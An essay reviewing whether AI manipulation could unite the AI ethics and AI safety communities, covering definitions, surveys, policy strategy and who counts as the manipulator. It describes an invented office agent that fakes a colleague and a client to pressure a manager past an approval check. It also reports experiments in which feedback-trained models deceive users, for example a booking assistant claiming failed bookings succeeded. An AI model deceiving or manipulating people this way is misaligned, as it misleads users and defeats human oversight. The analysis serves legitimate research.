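# AI manipulation as common ground between the AI ethics and AI safety communities

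## Who are the AI ethics and AI safety communities, and what is manipulation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems influence what people believe and do. Some of that influence is manipulation, meaning that it works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. Examples include a chatbot that flatters a user into staying online and an automated campaign of political lies. Two groups of researchers and advocates consider such manipulation a harm. The AI ethics community works mainly on injustice, accountability and harm from AI systems already in use. The AI safety community works mainly on misuse, loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system) and catastrophe from increasingly capable AI. The two have disagreed for years over which risks deserve attention, so a harm that both recognise is an obvious candidate for joint advocacy. How well manipulation suits that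 role depends partly on how deep the disagreement is and on whether both groups mean the same thing by "manipulation".

### The two communities

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) lists the typical problems of AI ethics as bias and its effect on social justice, deepfakes and misinformation, privacy, intellectual property, and AI systems' energy use. He describes the dominant concern of AI safety as existential risk, in which an AI system whose goals conflict with human values might become capable enough to take control from people and perhaps exterminate them. Häggström, a mathematician, sympathizes more with the safety side, which matters for some of his other claims but not much for this description.

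The two communities study different problems with different methods. AI ethics researchers audit deployed systems for discriminatory errors, document training data, and draw on law, sociology and testimony from people the systems affect. AI safety researchers reason about what a highly capable system would be motivated to do, test current models for dangerous abilities, and look for ways to train systems to keep to the goals their developers intended. The ethics community's best-known venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, and it also publishes in law reviews and policy journals. The safety community relies more on preprints, books for general readers and online forums. Both communities take part in the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

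Researchers have measured a gap between the two literatures, yet many people fit neither label. An older pair of names, "near-term" and "long-term", fit even less well. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that those names conflated four separate choices: whether to study current or much more advanced systems, whether to study immediate or distant effects, how much speculation to accept, and whether to prioritize very large harms. A researcher can combine these choices in any way. By their account, the AI Now Institute studied the immediate effects of current systems, while the Centre for the Governance of AI studied the distant effects of both present and future systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed themselves in between, studying the long-run effects of fairly ordinary AI. For example, injustice from today's algorithms could become permanent inequality,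 a problem that either community could consider its own and that the two labels tend to hide.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), likewise describe two overlapping communities with a good deal of goodwill between them. They add that the image of two hostile camps still affects who trusts whom, even if it is inaccurate. Häggström quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms until he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. Aaronson said he then learned that the two communities "despise each other".

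### The pause letter and the reply

The hostility reached a wide audience in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, and put control of civilisation at risk. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

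The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of ever larger language models. They were unhappy with the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted its backers' account of AI. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

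Gebru and her co-authors on the paper replied jointly on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They named three harms missing from the letter: the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduce oppression and damage the information ecosystem, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" lures people into trusting the output of systems like ChatGPT and shifts responsibility from the companies to the software. They held that the people who build the systems should be accountable for them.

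The reply also agreed with the letter on some points, though few people noticed. It endorsed the letter's call for watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic media from real media, and pointed out that its authors had proposed this in 2021. It also shared the signatories' view that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters alone. Legal theorists call this kind of overlap, on a concrete policy but not on the reasons for it, an incompletely theorised agreement. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, had a similar view of its own coalition. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), it accepted that not every signatory fully agreed with it and doubted that anyone could reach consensus on all the difficult issues.

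### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The reply's main charge was distraction, and others soon repeated it. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public bodies assess extreme risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and a *Washington Post* piece that called existential risk from AI purely hypothetical. Häggström compared the two sides and reports that calls for the other side to leave the debate came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. His impression calls for some caution, since he is a party to the dispute. By 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone had already found each camp disparaging the other. One called long-term concerns overblown, and some in the other held that their problems were far more important than any near-term ones.

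The charge combines two claims. The first is that catastrophe from AI is too speculative to deserve attention. This is still disputed, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically reviews two publications from the same year that predict ruin by superintelligent AI. The second is that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from bias and surveillance, as it would if the public, journalists and funders had a fixed amount of attention for AI risks. This could be true even if the danger were real. But the amount may not be fixed. Häggström points out that alarm about catastrophe might make people take the whole subject more seriously, and that the ethics community might gain more from the larger total than it loses from its smaller share. Writing in June 2024, he could cite only two preliminary studies, and both leaned towards a gain.

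The next year, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provided better evidence from three online survey experiments, with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants in total. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

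In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans to rate what AI was likely to cause or be capable of causing. They later suspected that this wording mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In Study 2, they therefore asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and what its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

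People who had just read about catastrophe mostly did not rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. Their ratings should have been lower if talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, though the Study 3 increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In Study 3, where participants answered all three questions, they also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them.

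One result does suggest distraction. In Study 2, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though after correction the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Study 3 found a rise of 0.11, which was not distinguishable from zero. The published p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. But the studies differed, since Study 3 had no British participants and asked each person to rate every statement, while Study 2 asked each person to rate one of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi summarise the evidence more fairly in their results, as "no consistent evidence of distraction", than in their title.

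Their participants were also members of the public answering a survey after reading a few headlines. The complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", a phrase Häggström quotes, is largely about grants, newspaper space and ministers' time, which the experiments did not measure. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Some readers on the safety side were less careful. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, cited the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

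For people planning a joint campaign, the more useful finding may be that the public already worries strongly about harms to everyday life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. Manipulation by a chatbot can affect at least relationships and mental health.

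### Persuasion, coercion, deception, manipulation

Persuasion in the broad sense is any attempt to change beliefs or choices, including by honest argument. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) contrast manipulation with the narrower idea of rational persuasion, which means giving people reasons they can weigh for themselves. Their longer law review article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She persuades them rationally if she argues that evening shoppers will bring them extra commission, or if she offers overtime pay they can turn down. She coerces them if she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, because that leaves them only one acceptable option. Coerced staff still understand their situation and can explain afterwards why they gave in. If she makes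 the threat without the authority to carry it out, she deceives them.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. Manipulation often involves deception but doesn't require it. During an argument, someone may wear their partner down by bringing up an unrelated matter the partner still feels guilty about, without saying anything false. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give an even clearer example, in which someone tries to keep a person off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened.

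### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by defining it as hidden influence. To manipulate someone is to intentionally and covertly influence their decision-making by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. These weaknesses might be a cognitive bias (a predictable error of judgement, such as giving weight to an irrelevant number), an emotion, or a circumstance such as money trouble. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Covertness is the only strictly necessary condition, and exploiting a weakness is the usual way to achieve it.

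On this account, manipulation harms a person's autonomy, their authorship of their own choices. People can therefore manipulate someone for that person's own good. Suppose you agree that you shouldn't drink tonight, and your friends quietly fill your social media feed with articles on the calories in alcohol. They have manipulated you, even though you end up doing what you think best. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a technology erodes autonomy therefore has to show it by experiment.

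A harder objection concerns guilt trips, which often happen in plain view. The philosopher Anne Barnhill counts a blatant guilt trip as manipulation, but Susser and colleagues do not. They argue that a target who cannot resist is coerced, and that one who could resist but gives in anyway is moved by bad reasons. This keeps their theory consistent, but neither description fits very well when a lonely or dependent person sees exactly what is going on and still cannot weigh it calmly. The broader definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses or exploits judgement, can include this case.

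### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues start from another concern, that an AI system may learn to manipulate people even if no designer intended it. They describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation vary, but don't propose a single definition.

The first is incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Suppose a recommender system shows a post to a user in state *s*₁ and receives a reward *r*₁, say for a click. The user then moves to state *s*₂, the system shows another post and receives *r*₂, and so on. If developers train the system to maximise the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …, it can gain by moving the user into states that yield more clicks. This incentive can exist even if training never finds the strategy.

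The intent condition is meant to separate systematic patterns of influence from accidents. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an influence if observers can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning about how the influence affects some objective. They state that they are not making a claim about machine minds or excusing designers. The condition's drawback is that there is no agreed way to measure intent.

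Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of what the system is doing to their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, which is close to the view of Susser and colleagues. The last dimension, harm, has to be judged against what would have happened otherwise, and somebody has to choose that comparison. People's opinions shift even without a recommender system, and observers can disagree about whether a particular shift is harmful or educational.

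The two accounts differ over influence that nobody planned. Suppose a video platform trains its recommender to maximise viewing time, and the system learns to steer people into very long series because viewers who have already spent ten hours on a series are reluctant to stop. No engineer planned this, and the viewers don't know it is happening. Susser and colleagues hold that the hiddenness must be intended, and that accidental influences probably do not damage a person's sense of authorship in the same way. By that test nobody has manipulated the viewers, at least until the company notices the pattern and keeps quiet about it. The case fits the four dimensions better: there is a clear incentive, a good deal of covertness and arguably harm, and there may be intent in the thin sense if the system pursues the strategy consistently. A law that requires human intent could fail to cover this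 case.

Later writers have combined the two accounts. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies incentive, intent and covertness to the European Union's ban on purposeful manipulative techniques, and warns that covertness is a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as an AI system covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. This definition keeps the secrecy of the 2019 one and makes the AI system the manipulator.

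### Three cases

Three invented cases show how much turns on these choices.

In case A, a lonely fifteen-year-old talks every night with a companion chatbot, a conversational system for friendship, romance or emotional support. Whenever she says good night, the chatbot answers that it will be sad without her and that she always leaves. She stays another hour. Nobody at the company wrote those lines, but the company trained the model in a way that rewarded long conversations. The girl can see the appeal to her guilt but not the commercial reason for it. Susser and colleagues could call that reason hidden, but to call the case manipulation they would also need someone who meant to hide it. For Carroll and colleagues, the incentive is clear, but intent and harm are open questions, and the harm depends partly on what she would otherwise have done with the evening.

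In case B, a political operator uses a model to send thousands of voters falsehoods tailored to their fears. A pensioner reads that a candidate will cut her pension, and a young father reads that the same candidate will close his son's school. The operator is using deception to manipulate voters, which fits the 2019 definition easily because a person planned it and hid it. It fits the four dimensions less well, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where people use AI to manipulate others, and the model here need not have any incentive of its own.

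In case C, a company gives a project to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools, but a manager must approve every large payment. When she hesitates over one, the agent, without being told to, writes to her as a senior colleague and as a furious client, neither of whom exists, and presses her to approve it. She knows she is being pressured but is wrong about who is doing it, much like the sales staff who believe an empty threat. Whether the 2019 definition applies depends on whether software can intend to hide something, while the less demanding notion of intent from 2023 requires only evidence of planning. Case C is also the closest of the three to what the safety community fears most. Häggström argues that a rogue AI system would not need robots to act on the physical world, because it could deceive people into acting for it.

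## Why might manipulation unite the two communities?

A companion chatbot that plays on a lonely teenager's guilt and an office agent that invents a furious client to get a payment approved look like problems for different specialists. In both cases, though, the influence works by getting around somebody's judgement, and a rule that restrained one might restrain the other. The case for building joint advocacy on this overlap has four premises:

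1. Each community has reasons of its own to regard manipulation by AI as a serious harm.
2. Some policies against manipulation would serve both sets of reasons.
3. The communities can back such a policy together without first settling which AI risks matter most.
4. They would achieve more together than by campaigning separately.

### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

The idea that people can cooperate on a policy without agreeing why it is right comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that judges and legislators often settle a concrete question without agreeing on the underlying theory. For instance, three people may want to protect endangered species for different reasons: one thinks humans have duties to nature, another values stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.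 They can all vote for the same law, which might not pass if they first had to agree on a philosophy of nature.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this idea to AI policy. Their "near-term" and "long-term" scholars correspond roughly to the ethics and safety communities. In their view, an incompletely theorised agreement is suited to cases where the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve and the parties share an urgent practical problem. The disagreement may be hard to resolve because nothing is likely to decide it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as such an agreement, since governments with very different ideas about where rights come from still adopted one list.

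Both conditions plausibly hold for AI. No experiment available today can show whether some future system will escape human control, and a legislator considering a chatbot bill has to vote this session. Stix and Maas acknowledge that others could contest their judgement of urgency, but it is easier to defend now than when they wrote, before the release of ChatGPT. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of American adults polled in May 2026 had used a large language model in the previous week.

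Others had already tried to end the dispute. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum proposed that the two factions unite around their common interest in AI. He thought a more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who develop it for the good of society. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh called the split a mistake and wanted more attention to the connections between near- and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped to replace the two labels with finer distinctions. All three proposals require people to think differently about the dispute. Stix and Maas argue that the differences are often exaggerated, partly because today's harms affect how vulnerable society will be to later dangers. But their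 proposal doesn't require anyone to change their mind, so it would still work if the differences were deep.

### The different reasons on each side

Stix and Maas sketch four areas where such agreements might work: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, the integrity of public discourse, and citizens' autonomy from "unaccountable perception control". The last two concern manipulation.

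For public discourse, they have in mind policies against disinformation made or spread with AI. They give both communities the same reason to support such policies, which is that a society's "epistemic security", roughly its ability to form reliable beliefs and make informed decisions, matters in both the near term and the long term. They don't spell out separate motives, but each community could have its own. An ethics researcher may care about the pensioner who votes because of a lie about her pension, and about which groups such campaigns target most. A safety researcher may add that a society unable to establish what is true will struggle to notice a dangerous AI system and respond to it.

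In perception control, authorities use opaque technology to shape what people see, and through it how they behave and what they value. Stix and Maas give each side different reasons to worry about it. On the near-term side they list hyper nudges (personalised prompts that adjust continually to data about the user), algocracy (government by algorithm) and surveillance capitalism (the business of collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and steer it). On the long-term side they name value lock-in, in which one generation acquires the technology to keep its values in force indefinitely. Both sides could support the same measures, and Stix and Maas suggest limits on deploying such tools, AI that preserves privacy, and transparency and accountability for whoever controls the tools.

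They also expect such policies to last, because a well-chosen rule does not depend on AI advancing and will not become obsolete if it does. They mention a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves. This requirement can apply to a simple scripted account, a modern chatbot and whatever comes next, so a safety researcher who expects rapid progress and an ethics researcher who doubts it can both support it.

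But people do the manipulating in all of these examples. Even lock-in, the long-term worry, is about a generation of humans having too much control over the future. None of the examples resembles the office agent, which deceives the manager though no one told it to. The argument that AI systems might learn to manipulate people by themselves comes from the safety community's own writing.

### Two routes to the same concern

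On the ethics side, much of the concern is based on human rights. In February 2019, the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, issued its *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*. The ministers warned that machine learning tools can increasingly predict choices and influence emotions and thoughts, sometimes subliminally. They thought finely personalised persuasion could damage people's "cognitive autonomy" and their right to form opinions and take decisions independently.

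The ministers shared many of the AI ethics community's priorities, though they were not AI ethics researchers themselves. They wanted discussions of data protection law to consider children and people from marginalised communities, who may be especially unaware of how companies exploit their data. They objected that inferring intimate details about individuals and sorting them into categories reinforces segregation and discrimination. They also worried about the power that manipulative tools give to public or private bodies that use them without democratic oversight. They warned of "political redlining", in which an election campaign speaks only to the voters it is most likely to sway.

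They asked member states to open a public debate on where permissible persuasion ends and unacceptable manipulation begins, and to provide effective legal guarantees against such manipulation. They suggested that it might include influence that is subliminal, exploits vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroaches on the independence and authenticity of a decision. This is broader than the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues described the same year.

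Safety researchers came to manipulation through a technical problem. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind studied what might go wrong if developers accidentally give a language system the wrong objective, and they expected deceptive and manipulative language to be among the results. For example, a developer who wants a model to be truthful might reward it whenever human raters approve of its answers. The model can then earn reward by convincing the raters of something untrue, and training may strengthen that habit.

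In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside extended the concern from single systems to society. They expected increasingly humanlike systems to form lasting relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result. They warned that if highly persuasive systems were everywhere, the information environment could change so much that people would lose control of their own future. Loss of control is a safety concern, but the remedies they considered, none of which they thought would be airtight, included legal action and requiring AI agents to identify themselves, both familiar from the ethics literature.

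Interviews with people who signed the 2023 pause letter suggest that some individuals share the worries of both communities. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), the reinforcement learning researcher Andrew Barto feared that propagandists would use AI to "manipulate the political landscape". The same paper considers emotional manipulation by powerful AI systems worrying even when it is not global in scale. The letter's critics could also recognise political propaganda and emotional pressure on individuals as harms.

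The two literatures overlapped somewhat. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, who co-wrote *Alignment of Language Agents*, also contributed to a long survey of ethical and social risks from language models later in 2021. But the starting points differ enough to support the claim that each community has its own reasons to worry about manipulation. Someone can accept everything in the ministers' declaration and still think loss of control is a fantasy. Worrying about a badly chosen training objective likewise requires no interest in human rights law.

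### How many AI researchers worry about it?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents the newest survey, which respondents answered in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 77 per cent thought that large-scale manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 83 per cent for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 46 per cent for a very powerful AI with badly set goals.

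The previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had similar results. Of the 1,345 people who answered these questions in 2023, 79 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about manipulation of public opinion and 86 per cent about false information. The later figures are slightly lower, but chance could easily explain the differences.

For joint advocacy, the 31-point gap between manipulation and badly set goals may matter more than either figure. A campaign against manipulation could appeal to many researchers who are less concerned by the usual safety arguments. But respondents did not have to say why a scenario concerned them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that they may have thought it especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. Two people could therefore give the same answer for different reasons, which is roughly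 what an incompletely theorised agreement needs.

The survey is weaker evidence about the two communities. Only 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited for the newest edition replied, although the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups had responded at similar rates in 2023. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six venues, which did not include the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency or the forums where much safety work appears. The results therefore describe AI researchers in general, many of whom belong to neither community. The scenario also concerns large-scale public opinion, so the figures do not cover companion chatbots or agents that deceive their supervisors.

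Prompted answers can also exaggerate how much people think about an issue. Portfolio mentions another survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio rightly adds that this does not contradict the AI Impacts results, since a person can take an extreme risk seriously while other problems come first in daily life. The 77 per cent may likewise think about their scenario less than their answers suggest, because the survey described it to them before they chose a level of concern.

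In the poll by Rainie and Anderson, 22 per cent of people who use large language models said they had felt manipulated, which suggests that a campaigner would not need to explain the problem from scratch. The figure does not measure how often manipulation happens, because covert influence may go unnoticed and people may feel manipulated when they are not.

### Would a united front achieve more?

Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes experts influence policy much more when they act together than as separate subgroups. They worry that quarrelling scholars will compete for policymakers' attention, and that policymakers will come to see them as interest groups rather than a community of experts. They also think the opportunity is closing, because the framing of a policy problem becomes harder to change over time.

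They support the assumption with three historical cases. In the early 2000s, a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to promote political engagement with responsible development. By contrast, biologists worried about recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on shared standards. Opponents of anti-ballistic missile systems, including technical and social scientists, agreed on concrete goals, built links with policymakers and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

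These cases make the assumption plausible, but three chosen examples cannot establish it. They also do not directly test whether people can cooperate for different reasons. Stix and Maas themselves attribute the missile campaigners' success partly to a high level of consensus, and a coalition of AI ethics and safety researchers would start with much less.

A better argument comes from the politics of AI regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the public broadly favours strong rules on AI but ranks the issue low among its priorities. When voters pay little attention, elites and institutions largely decide policy. Trippenbach and colleagues thought in 2025 that the result would probably favour the industry, given a powerful technology lobby and a sympathetic administration in Washington. Two small groups of experts who contradict each other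 in front of legislators are poorly placed to oppose that lobby. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that advocates need to mobilise the public, which a pact between experts would not do by itself.

### Three warnings

One of the three warnings Stix and Maas give about their own proposal is that an incompletely theorised agreement can be brittle, because the parties have not examined why they agree and so may not see where the agreement ends. For example, both communities might support a law requiring AI systems to identify themselves, and a legislator might then offer to exempt systems that companies use only with their own staff. An ethics group concerned with consumers and voters might accept. For a safety group, the exemption might remove the part of the law it cared about most, because the law would no longer cover cases like the office agent.

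Such an agreement is also a stopgap. Stix and Maas think people still need to argue about the underlying questions over the longer term. If the communities hurry to agree on policy X, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. For example, a coalition that has spent two years campaigning for warning labels on chatbots might be slow to ask whether labels work.

Finally, the parties may agree on a vague principle and mistake it for a policy. Stix and Maas contrast the statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development with a certification scheme that requires particular safety tests. They call vague agreement the worst of both worlds, because it discourages open argument about principles without producing any action. Sunstein had described how people can agree on an abstraction such as free speech but not on what it requires. This mistake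 is easy to make with manipulation. Almost everyone will sign a statement that AI should not manipulate people, including people who disagree about whether an open appeal to guilt is manipulation.

### Five tests for a bridge issue

The premises and warnings together suggest five tests that a bridge issue should pass. Stix and Maas did not propose these tests, which are original to this reference.

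1. Both communities see a harm.
2. Both can name the same concrete policy against it.
3. The policy survives their different reasons for supporting it.
4. Both accept the evidence.
5. Neither community's priorities are displaced.

Judging by what both communities have written, manipulation probably passes the test of shared harm. The test of a concrete policy guards against vague principles, and one way to apply it is to see whether the two communities could draft the same sentence of a bill. Their agreement could still be brittle if they support the policy for different reasons. Advocates can check this in advance by asking each side which amendments would make it withdraw its support. If the answers differ, an opponent can split the communities by offering the right amendment.

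Shared evidence matters because a stopgap agreement needs some way to improve. If both sides accept the same findings, they can revise the policy together when new ones arrive. Stix and Maas note that the communities may disagree about what counts as evidence. Some researchers treat the failures of present systems as small-scale demonstrations of what more advanced ones might do, and others consider that extrapolation unwarranted. The communities can also disagree about surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the 2023 AI Impacts survey alongside the familiar charge of distraction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace later defended the survey's estimates of extinction risk, pointing out that four versions of the question had drawn similar answers. A researcher who distrusts those estimates may also distrust the survey's figures on manipulation.

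There was also little direct evidence of harm to public opinion when the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) appeared. It cites a review of 99 studies of fake news, only eight of which tried to measure direct effects. The report cautions that such findings do not show that people are resilient to manipulation. But an advocate who claims that AI has already swung elections could lose allies in either community who have read the review.

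The test of whether joint work displaces other work comes partly from the dispute over distraction and partly from the warning that one policy can crowd out a better one. Whatever effect headlines have on public concern, an organisation has limited staff and money. A group that audits hiring software for discrimination may have to postpone an audit to work on a chatbot bill, and a safety group may have to move researchers off its tests for loss of control. Stix and Maas do not want the communities to merge, and they accept that some projects will matter to only one of them. On that view, a joint campaign should leave each group able to continue work that the other would not choose to fund.

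## Who is the manipulator: the company, the user or the model?

A law against manipulation has to apply to somebody, so the two communities must agree on whom it should bind if they want to draft one together. The AI ethics community usually names the company that builds or sells a system. The AI safety community worries, more than most people do, about the model itself. Both also recognise that a person or a state can use a system to manipulate others. The three invented cases from the first section look different depending on which of these is treated as the manipulator.

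| Case | The company | The user | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a companion chatbot makes a lonely teenager feel guilty for leaving | Rewarded long conversations in training and earns money from them | The only user is the target | Produces lines that nobody wrote |
| B: a political operator sends voters tailored lies | Supplied the tool and may have done little to restrict it | Planned the lies and chose the targets | Carries out instructions |
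| C: an office agent invents a colleague and a client to get a payment approved | Trained the agent and sold it for this kind of work | The employer set the task but did not ask for deception | Invents people as a means of finishing the task |

### The company

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors hold the company responsible. In the DAIR statement, their reply to the pause letter, they wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their summary that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this view, the company in case A is responsible for what its chatbot tells the girl, whether or not an employee wrote the words. The company is also responsible for part of case B, because the DAIR statement calls for builders to be accountable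 for what their systems produce.

There is good evidence that companies have a motive. A company has to pay professional annotators to rate a chatbot's replies, but its users' ratings are free, and a chatbot that pleases its users may keep them on the platform longer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention both attractions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot from Chai Research. They thought the chatbot's messages resembled those in their own experiments and could have resulted from training for engagement.

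A few notorious cases can't establish the cause, though, and in another case Williams and colleagues knew of, the platform had not disclosed whether it trained on feedback. A company can also have a motive to manipulate without planning to. The company in case A profits from the girl's extra hour, but its engineers may not know why she stayed.

### The person or state using the system

In case B the manipulator is clearly the operator, who wrote the instructions, picked the voters and hid his purpose. Both communities accept this answer for cases like this. The Council of Europe warned about them in its declaration, and safety researchers study the same problem as misuse. Carroll and colleagues set such cases aside to study what systems may do without their designers foreseeing or intending it, and noted that others had already studied deliberate manipulation extensively.

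This answer makes the operator responsible, but it works less well when nobody intends to manipulate anyone. The employer in case C wanted a project finished. In case A the only user is the girl herself, and blaming her would be perverse. Yet if the company trains on its users' behaviour, she helps to shape the model every time she stays longer. Williams and colleagues point out that users can teach a model harmful behaviour, deliberately or by accident, through what they reward.

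### The model

Safety researchers add the model because sometimes neither the company nor the user is the manipulator. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues warned in 2021 that a badly chosen training objective might lead a language system to manipulate people. More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defined the AI system as the manipulator. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a model could become manipulative without anyone planning it. It may copy manipulative behaviour from the human writing it is trained to imitate, or it may learn to manipulate during training on human feedback because doing so earns better feedback.

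This answer suits cases A and C but adds little to case B. Unlike the other answers, it identifies a cause without making anyone responsible. A model can't pay a fine or apologise, so whoever accepts this answer still has to decide which person or organisation should act on it.

### How approval can turn into manipulation

Training on user approval is the better understood of the two routes. It takes four steps:

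1. A developer lets a model talk to many users and collects their ratings.
2. The model's replies vary by chance. Of two people tempted to gamble, one gets a firm warning and the other a slightly more indulgent answer.
3. The indulgent answer gets the higher rating, so training makes answers like it more likely.
4. The developer repeats the process with the altered model. Chance variation now starts from a more indulgent average, and some replies go further still.

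An AI system can come to manipulate people without anyone writing or approving a manipulative line, if its developer treats ratings as a measure of how good its replies are. Ratings are an imperfect measure because people like to hear that they are right, usually rate a reply before they have seen its consequences, and can't rate what they didn't see the system do.

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, in four kinds of conversation with about 128,000 different openings. The chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by drink, gambling or theft, and as a booking assistant using a tool that kept failing without the customer seeing. It also advised people who were wondering whether to try something harmful, and answered political questions. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers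 trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the new version.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist praised a pharmacist's plan to pay for her gambling by selling medicine taken from work. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk customers out of their trips. The adviser left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and the political chatbot agreed with its users no matter how extreme they were. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Gemma 2, another family of models, including a version with more than three times as many parameters.

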